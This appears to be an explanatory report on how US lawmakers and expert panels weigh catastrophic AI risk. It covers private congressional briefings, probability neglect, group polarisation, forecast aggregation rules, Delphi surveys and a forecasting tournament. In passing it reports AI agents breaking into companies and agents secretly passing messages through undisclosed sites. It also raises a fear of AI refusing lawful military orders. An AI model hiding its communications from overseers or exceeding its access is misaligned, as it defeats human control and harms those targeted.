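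Of the three events, the December session came closest to a debate between people who disagreed about catastrophe. The public can read the guests' prepared statements, but without a transcript, outsiders can't tell how Bengio answered Ng or which of them the senators found more convincing. The four hosts published a roadmap for AI policy the following May, but Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Congress has since passed no guardrails on AI development.

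### The House roundtable of April 2026

The House roundtable, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", was informal but not secret. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Representative Dave Min, names eight members and quotes most of them. Congress was also debating the war with Iran, surveillance powers and funding for the Department of Homeland Security that day.

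The members raised as wide a range of worries as at any hearing. James Walkinshaw of Virginia was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive government data. William Timmons of South Carolina asked about pornographic images made with a real person's likeness. John McGuire of Virginia feared that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona brought up the military's use of AI in Iran and AI's energy use. Several members were anxious about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was limiting to selected customers because it appeared able to break into banks and government agencies.

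Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, who had warned a House hearing about superintelligence the year before, said the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns.

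Crane's wording made it hard to get a useful answer. Almost any honest expert would agree that AI might "in any way" lead to destruction, so agreement would tell Crane very little. Atkinson's reply was more definite, but it included no probability and, as reported, no reason. The two men were in the same room with no time limit, so Crane could have asked what evidence would change Atkinson's mind.

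Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails" in place, and pictured the house on fire in ten years. Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for the effects of AI on people's lives. Members rarely talk like this in their five-minute turns at hearings, but here they did so knowing they could be quoted. If the format made them more candid, its informality probably contributed more than secrecy.

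### The Sanders briefing of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders had written to the other senators, inviting them to a private, bipartisan, one-hour briefing a week later. Sanders cited Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic and wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions". The guests were to be Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024; Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

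Hinton attended the briefing, and *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, an article by Fourlis (2026) in the Greek edition of HuffPost, reports his warning that perhaps a year remained to set limits on AI. Three days later, Tegmark told Fox that he thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the US (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark has campaigned for years to get this kind of attention, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the senators were persuaded. Private briefings also have no official attendance list, so it is hard to tell whether any senators attended who were not already worried.

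The accounts of Hinton's views show why the lack of a transcript matters. According to an automatically generated summary above the Greek article, he proposed a law to build off switches into advanced models. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that he told CNN the same week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. He may well believe both, since a switch could be useful for a few years and then fail against a more capable system. But a senator voting on a kill-switch bill would want to know which point he stressed in the private meeting.

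That decision came up on the evening of the briefing, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch for rogue AI. He used a procedure that any one senator can stop, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, as Touchberry (2026) describes in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. According to Fox News, Paul told reporters the next day that it "would be crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, and that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate the rules. Sanders's guests could not have met that demand. Kennedy said his Republican colleagues had no appetite to do anything.

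Events that month suggest that the briefing changed little. It did not inspire Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which he had announced on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled the bill on 23 September, and it would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Senators of both parties were meanwhile negotiating a more modest safety bill, which Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected them to introduce as early as the week of the briefing. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election.

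### What privacy changes

Members are likely to speak more freely in a private meeting than in a hearing. A member with five minutes on camera usually arrives with a prepared question and often wants a clip to post online. In private, a member can ask something basic, keep asking until the answer makes sense, and admit to being frightened or confused without an opponent using it in an advert. Members can also listen to the case for pausing AI development without having to take a position on it.

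Private meetings do not necessarily give members more time, however. If each of Sanders's three guests spoke for ten minutes, the remaining half hour was enough for six members to have five minutes each. The House hearing of June 2025 had time for fourteen members.

Some of the best evidence on how privacy affects deliberation comes from central banking. In 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Federal Reserve began publishing them with a five-year delay. The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage later found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman once they knew the transcripts would be published. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that newer members also conformed more, but came better prepared. If the same held for legislators,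 they would speak more frankly in private but prepare less. However, central bankers do not run for re-election, and disagreeing about interest rates is quite different from admitting a fear of extinction.

Members of Congress seem fairly willing to voice that fear in public. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Sen. Blumenthal's office, quotes the senator asking at the July 2023 public hearing about an AI that might develop a pandemic virus or decide by itself to contaminate Washington's water. Five days before the Sanders briefing, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

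Sanders had also held a public event, a livestreamed panel in April 2026 of American and Chinese computer scientists, with Tegmark among the four speakers. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* records that all four thought prominent warnings were not overstated, including Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Tegmark put the chance higher. This event, which shared its host and one guest with the private one, produced the kind of number that members rarely ask for at hearings. The panel's unanimity is a reason for caution, since Sanders chose the speakers. He also said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, which overlooks the closed forum of December 2023.

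Experts' employers may limit their candour more than cameras do. Kokotajlo told the Senate's public "Rogue AI" hearing that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely about the industry, and Hinton left Google in 2023 for the same reason. Private meetings could be most useful for hearing from people who still work at these companies and cannot say everything in public, but Sanders invited none of them.

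Sanders could leave out the companies, and nobody had the right to add a witness, as the minority party has at a hearing. With the companies absent, no one in the room had an interest in challenging the guests' claims. Legislators can just as easily hear only from the companies. On 29 September President Trump met the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX at the White House, and Speaker Mike Johnson joined them for the media briefing afterwards. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). A legislator who went only to Sanders's event and one who talked only to those executives could come away with opposite ideas of the danger, and they would have no transcripts to compare.

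Three cases cannot isolate the effect of the format, because they also differed in timing, host, chamber and number of guests. The forums took place before any AI agents had broken into a real company. The April roundtable followed Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, and the September briefing followed the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. In the same week as the invitation, according to Stan, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages. Members might have been just as alarmed at a public hearing, as some were at the end of that month.

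A fair test of whether privacy changes the questions asked would have the same legislators question the same experts in a public session and a private one in the same week. Someone would have to record the private session, and legislators who knew about the recording might speak as they do at hearings.

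## How groups judge small chances of very large losses

Legislators have seldom asked witnesses how likely an AI catastrophe is, either at hearings or, as far as outsiders can tell, in private. An estimate might not help them much, because most people exaggerate some small probabilities and ignore others, and group discussion can make either mistake worse.

### Expected loss and its critics

The standard way to compare a rare disaster with an ordinary harm is by expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature can fund only one of two measures. One would prevent a harm that is otherwise certain to kill 50,000 people. The other would remove a 1 percent chance of an event that would kill 10 million. The expected loss from the event is 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 100,000 deaths, which is twice the certain loss. By this standard the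 legislature should remove the remote risk and let the 50,000 die. The two measures would rank equally if the probability were 0.5 percent.

Many people reject that conclusion because, in 99 cases out of 100, the legislature will have let 50,000 people die to prevent something that was never going to happen. Defenders of expected loss answer that a government facing hundreds of independent risks will save the most lives over time if it always tackles the largest expected loss. That argument is convincing for road safety and medicine, but less so for a danger that a country faces only once.

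Other critics think the calculation makes the catastrophe look too small. Ten million deaths at once would probably be worse than 200 separate disasters of 50,000, because hospitals, food supplies and governments could fail and many more people could die afterwards.

The comparison also depends on the 1 percent estimate. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 5 percent, the expected loss is between 1,000 and 500,000 deaths, which could be more or less than the certain 50,000. An advocate can also exploit this method by describing a disaster so large that they can win the argument with a tiny probability that nobody can check. For example, a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth has an expected loss of 80,000 deaths, which is also more than the certain 50,000.

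Some people object to a risk for reasons unrelated to its estimated size. Renn, Webler and Johnson (1991), in *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, observed that professionals in disputes over nuclear and chemical waste judged risks mainly by expected losses. The public cared more about long-term effects, unfair siting, lack of personal control and how fast a technology was spreading. Agencies tended to treat these disagreements about values as disagreements about facts. Citizens then had to present their values as factual claims, and officials thought the citizens were irrational. Likewise, someone who objects that AI companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it may have estimated that risk correctly.

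### Exaggerating small risks and ignoring them

People who do care about the numbers still tend to distort them. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed a formula for the weight that people give to a probability p when they face a possible loss:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69

For a 1 percent chance, p^δ is about 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is about 0.9931. Their sum, 1.0348, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so people treat a 1 percent chance of loss roughly as if it were 4 percent. In the invented example, the remote event would feel like 400,000 deaths, which is eight times the certain loss instead of twice.

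Tversky and Kahneman derived the formula from an experiment in which 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford chose between gambles and sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions. They used these choices to work out which sure loss seemed as bad as each gamble. For a 1 percent chance of losing $400, the median was $14, although the expected loss is only $4. For a 1 percent chance of losing $200, it was $3, slightly above the expected $2. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices, so the losses were imaginary, and none of the questions involved lives. Tversky and Kahneman say the curve fits well between 5 and 95 percent, so the 1 percent figure is outside its best range. They warn that people may greatly overweight probabilities nearer zero or neglect them altogether.

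*Probability Neglect*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), collects evidence that people give too little weight to probability when they judge risks. In one insurance experiment, people offered little or nothing to cover a risk below a certain probability, and much more than the expected loss above it. In another study, 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seatbelt after researchers told them that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or one in 4 million. But for someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years, about 40,000 trips, the risk adds up to 1 percent.

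Sunstein thinks it can be sensible for one person to ignore a risk of one in 500,000. A regulator should not, because if 200 million people each face that risk, about 400 of them will die, and the regulator will learn of the deaths. A one-in-500,000 chance that all 200 million die together has the same expected loss but would almost certainly kill no one. A legislature that ignored this risk would nearly always appear to have been right, and nothing would prompt it to reconsider.

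People also have trouble telling one small risk from another. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which each person saw only one risk, and people were willing to pay about the same premium to insure against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in 10 million, which is a hundred times smaller. Showing people several risks together, or giving them familiar risks for comparison, makes the differences easier to judge. This is a reason to give a committee a table of risks instead of one witness describing one danger, although people who see two risks at once still respond less to the difference than they should.

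### When severity crowds out probability

A frightening enough outcome can make people stop considering how likely it is, which Sunstein calls "probability neglect". The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that might end badly and to say what they would pay to avoid the bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median payment was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of it and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10 for the same increase in probability.

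Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, while others read that the cancer "eats away at the internal organs". When the risk was ten times higher, at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the average payment rose by much less than tenfold in both groups. It rose by 173 percent (from $71 to $194) among those who had the plain description and by 81 percent (from $133 to $241) among those who had the gruesome one. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that gruesome descriptions make people less sensitive to probability.

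Two of Sunstein's other findings matter more for public hearings. When people discuss an unlikely danger, their concern rises even if most of what they hear is credible reassurance, perhaps because talking about a disaster makes it easier to picture. And when people hear two competing accounts of a danger, they lean towards the more alarming one, regardless of its source. The clip from *The Matrix* that House members watched at their June 2025 hearing showed a loss of control of AI without any estimate of its probability.

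Neglecting probability isn't always a mistake. Sunstein allows that people who cannot assign a probability at all may do well to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Few people are that ignorant about loss of control of AI, though some would say nobody can estimate its probability. Somebody who thinks a takeover is far less likely than a serious cyberattack already has a rough probability in mind, and a legislator can ask about it.

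A single committee can overestimate one small risk and dismiss another. A vivid break-in by AI agents may lead its members to treat loss of control as imminent, while they treat an engineered pandemic as impossible because they have no equally vivid example of one.

### What discussion does to a group

In theory, discussion should correct these errors, because members can point out what others have missed. It can also amplify the errors through group polarisation, in which members end up with a more extreme version of the view most of them already held.

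Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this on 63 Colorado citizens, in groups from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Every group discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three subjects, and the conservatives were more conservative. The working paper, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, adds that members of each group agreed with one another more and that the gap between the two cities had grown.

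A group of like-minded people mostly hears arguments for the side it already favours, and members who want approval tend to keep their doubts to themselves. If the same happened when groups discussed a rare risk, worried groups would become more worried and sceptical groups would dismiss the danger. Bernie Sanders's private briefing and President Trump's meeting with technology executives, both in September 2026, were one-sided enough that this could have happened.

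A group can be right to settle on a more extreme estimate than any of its members reached alone. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay on combining forecasts, describes two experts who both begin by thinking an event 50 percent likely. Each then finds separate evidence against it and drops to 25 percent. When they pool their evidence, they should drop further, to 10 percent, because the two pieces are independent. If both experts had read the same report, they should have stayed at 25 percent.

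The setting of the discussion also matters. Sunstein (2000) noted that the groups in James Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarise, and attributed this to the materials they receive, which set out competing claims on each issue. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues including Fishkin, reported a larger test covering 21 deliberative polls, in which 5,736 people talked in 372 small groups. It counted each group's view on each issue as one case, giving 2,601 cases. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4 percent of cases and otherwise stayed put or moved the other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.022 towards the middle. Members became more alike in 59.5 percent of cases, but only slightly.

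These participants had still changed their minds a good deal. For example, the share of Republican participants who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 percent after discussions that covered immigrants' taxes and crime rates (Colorado Politics, 2026, citing Fishkin's research).

Luskin and colleagues credit the polls' random samples and balanced briefings, along with the way the groups are formed and run. Organisers assign participants to groups at random, so a group is unlikely to consist of like-minded people. Moderators discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion, and nobody asks the group to agree on anything. The study cannot separate the effects of these features, since all the polls shared them, and Fishkin has a stake in the method he invented. The polls measured opinions about policy and were not designed to test whether balanced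 discussion makes people better at judging a one-in-1,000 chance.

### Ten estimates and three answers

Many groups avoid the problems of discussion by having members write down estimates separately and then combining them. The rule for combining them can decide the result. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an event that would kill 10 million people. Nine say 0.1 percent and one says 20 percent. The median estimate is 0.1 percent, but the mean is about 2.1 percent.

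- The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by ten: (9 × 0.1 + 20) / 10 = 2.09 percent.
- The median is the middle of the ranked estimates, which is 0.1 percent.
- For the geometric mean of odds, each probability becomes odds (0.1 percent is 1 to 999, and 20 percent is 1 to 4). Multiplying all ten odds and taking the tenth root gives about 1 to 575, or 0.17 percent.

| Rule | Combined probability | Expected deaths | More than the certain 50,000? |
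|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.09% | 209,000 | Yes |
| Median | 0.1% | 10,000 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | About 17,000 | No |

The same ten people have given the legislature opposite advice, depending on a choice that may appear only in a footnote.

Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 20 percent. The median, 0.1 percent, is what the typical expert believes. It would be the same if the tenth expert had said 90 percent, so it is a poor guide for legislators to how bad things might be if the majority is wrong. The mean, 2.09 percent, is the right figure if one of the ten has the correct answer and nobody knows which. But 2 of those 2.09 percentage points come from the tenth expert, so the mean depends almost entirely on that person's judgment.

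The geometric mean of odds gives extremely low estimates more influence than the arithmetic mean does. If one of the nine had said one in a billion instead of 0.1 percent, the geometric figure would have fallen from 0.17 to 0.04 percent, and the arithmetic mean only from 2.09 to 2.08 percent. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric figure zero. This makes the rule easy to abuse where companies have a say in choosing the experts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out another flaw. When three experts assign probabilities to three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the combined probabilities may not add up to 100 percent.

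However, readers who commented on the essay pointed out that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, both the geometric mean and the median have been more accurate than the arithmetic mean. But accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on rare disasters. A common score squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so zero is perfect. If no disaster occurs, a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001 and one of 2.09 percent scores 0.0004. Both scores are excellent, and it would take hundreds of similar cases to tell which forecast was right.

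Two of the comments describe groups very like the ten experts. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would be a foolish basis for buying tickets. In the other, the group estimates the chance of catching a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people judge by the length of the sequence and again say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. Because the numbers are identical, no formula can show that the high estimate is nonsense in the first case and the only informed answer in the second, so somebody has to ask the tenth person for their reasons.

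### Consensus and the lone warning

A group that must agree on a joint text may never reach that question. If the ten experts had to sign one statement, the easiest wording would be something like "a small but real risk". That fits the nine estimates of 0.1 percent and can be stretched to cover the one of 20 percent, but it loses the tenth expert's warning. Luskin and colleagues note that it is hardly surprising when members of a group told to reach consensus end up with similar views, and they suspect that pressure to agree also interferes with weighing the evidence.

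A group can agree on a probability and then leave it out of its written report. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

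A unanimity rule gives a lone dissenter a veto, but the value of that veto depends on what happens when the group fails to agree. One worried expert can stop a company from releasing a model if the release requires the panel to agree that the model is safe. But if the government can't act until the panel agrees that the model is dangerous, one sceptic can block that finding, and the worried expert's veto is useless. Most AI legislation so far lets companies proceed unless somebody shows a reason to stop them, so in practice the sceptic usually has more power.

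Some procedures are designed to keep disagreements visible. Renn and colleagues held a Group Delphi before putting a question about sewage sludge disposal to panels of New Jersey residents. Experts met for a day and answered a questionnaire in groups of three to five. Groups with diverging answers had to justify them to everyone, and the organisers then reshuffled the groups and repeated the process until the answers had clearly converged. Renn and colleagues wanted any remaining dissent defined clearly enough for the residents to see the full range of opinion, and suggested inviting the leading opponents to answer questions in person. The experts are not anonymous, as they would be in an ordinary Delphi study, so a junior expert may find it harder to hold out against a famous one.

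A published dissent lets the minority explain its view in its own words. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. By his own account, he threatened to take his name off the report before the commission agreed to print his assessment as an appendix. A compromise figure would have hidden the thousandfold disagreement and the greater pessimism of the people closest to the hardware. Two of the shuttle program's 135 flights ended in disaster.

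Dissents can also mislead. Most will not be as prescient as Feynman's, and because people lean towards the more alarming account, readers may give an unexplained "20 percent" more weight than it deserves. A dissent is most useful to legislators if the dissenter states which step of the majority's reasoning is wrong and what evidence would settle the matter. In the virus example, the dissenter needed only to write that the sequence is in the database.

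## Expert panels and forecasting surveys

A dissenting expert's warning can reach legislators only if the panel's format leaves room for it. Some panels write a joint report in words that every member can accept. Others survey members separately, often without bringing them together, and publish the spread of their numerical estimates. Joint reports are good at explaining how a disaster might happen but usually leave out how likely it is. Surveys give probabilities but can leave out the reasons behind them.

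### The Delphi procedure

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. They wanted to combine specialists' judgments without the social pressure of a face-to-face meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early use in 1963, in which seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The steps have changed little since:

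1. The organisers recruit people who know the subject.
2. Each person answers the same questionnaire alone, usually giving reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, without names.
4. Each person answers again and may change any answer. The organisers often repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. The organisers publish the final answers, including how far the experts still disagree.

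Experts don't have to contradict a superior or publicly admit to changing their minds. But if their answers move closer together, readers can't tell whether the experts were persuaded by each other's arguments or just felt uncomfortable being so far from the median. A group can also look more united than it was if those who disagreed most drop out.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI. Those studies covered subjects such as health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. Two newer studies asked directly about catastrophic harm.

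### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, who ran the larger survey, recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers, and approached others through professional networks. Candidates needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them, about one in five, completed the survey.

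For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of these efforts short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have steered the answers. Experts may therefore have had quite different policies in mind.

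The first round ran in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts received charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and a language model's summary of those comments, and they could then revise their ratings. The summary on AI pursuing its own goals included both predictions of sophisticated attacks on infrastructure and the view that AI has no true goals, so minority opinions reached the rest of the panel. The questionnaire came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

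On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of more than 10 percent of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The five that they expected to be most severe were:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
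| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning races that push developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Mitigations also cut the figure for AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals, by eight percentage points to 9 percent. The figures for environmental harm, inequality, dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation stayed above 10 percent. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent.

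The 18 risks are not independent, because one AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the figures. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10 percent chance each, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The figures are also means, so a few very high answers can pull them up, and the experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe.

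The answer format may have raised the numbers too. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people who divide probability among a list of categories lean towards equal shares. An equal split over five levels puts 20 percent on catastrophe, close to what the experts gave the worst risks. Other risks scored much lower, so this does not prove that the format produced the result. But the experts might well have given smaller numbers if they had been asked only for the chance of a million deaths.

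The panel included few experts from some regions and sectors. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe, 17 in Asia, three in Latin America and two in Africa. Nine worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government. Thirty-four people rated environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. Experts rated only the risks they were familiar with, so cybersecurity specialists rated cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues accept that people may be especially worried about their own subject.

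A more important gap for catastrophic risk is that the panel had almost no room for the many machine-learning researchers who never think about it, since all but three of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Those researchers might have given lower answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Recruiting only risk specialists makes sense in the first case but biases the result in the second.

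The experts agreed far more about who should act than about how likely disaster was. For most risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public most exposed. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which safeguards would work.

### Which laws experts thought workable

RAND researchers did ask that, with a much smaller panel. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy over three online rounds in January and February 2025. The specialists assessed whether 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give developers a reason to make catastrophe less likely were desirable and feasible.

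The panel was unsure about most of the policy categories, and by the last round it had become more sceptical that they could be put into practice. It found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising. Mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors ranked lowest. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-designed disclosure programmes, as well as legal safe harbours to protect researchers from lawsuits when they test a company's model for dangerous flaws. The panel thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

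That forecast has held up so far. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, while the Senate's safety talks stalled in September 2026. But the ranking is partly circular as advice to legislators, because a measure can look unfeasible when experts expect legislators to reject it. A senator who reads "least promising" as "would not work" has mistaken a prediction of the senator's own vote for a judgment about whether audits work. The panel also finished its work more than a year before both RAND's publication of the results and the Hugging Face break-in, which changed what some senators were willing to consider.

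In the two Delphi studies, Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, while RAND's panel put voluntary standards near the top. An expert could hold both views, because the first is about what is needed to address the danger and the second is about what seems achievable.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Unlike Delphi's anonymous questionnaires, the tournament gave participants months to argue with one another and awarded prizes for good written arguments. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. The others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier contests on short-term questions, mostly about politics and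 economics.

Experts and superforecasters first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of their own group. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams debated and forecast again before a final stage. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, puts the typical effort at dozens of hours per person.

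Nobody can collect a prize in 2100, so for the long-range questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. These are the median forecasts for AI, from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, which Hadshar published with the institute:

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
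|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the risk of extinction is about eight times as high. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Those more worried answered that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, that it might improve itself until it found some other way, and that it would need to succeed only once.

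Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of debate. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. A more charitable explanation is that many participants had heard the main arguments before taking part.

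Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk, but this may not mean that better forecasters worry less. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

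The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100. For a hypothetical $50 billion with no existing spending, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first after the tournament. They seem to have favoured AI for the $10,000 because they thought it was neglected at the time, not because they thought it was the greatest danger.

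The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their views the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group saw a 40 percent chance of severe harm from AI, such as a major fall in population, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come.

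### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with events for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have come due. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by July 2025, when they did so. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters' probabilities averaged 9.7 percent and experts' averaged 24.6 percent.

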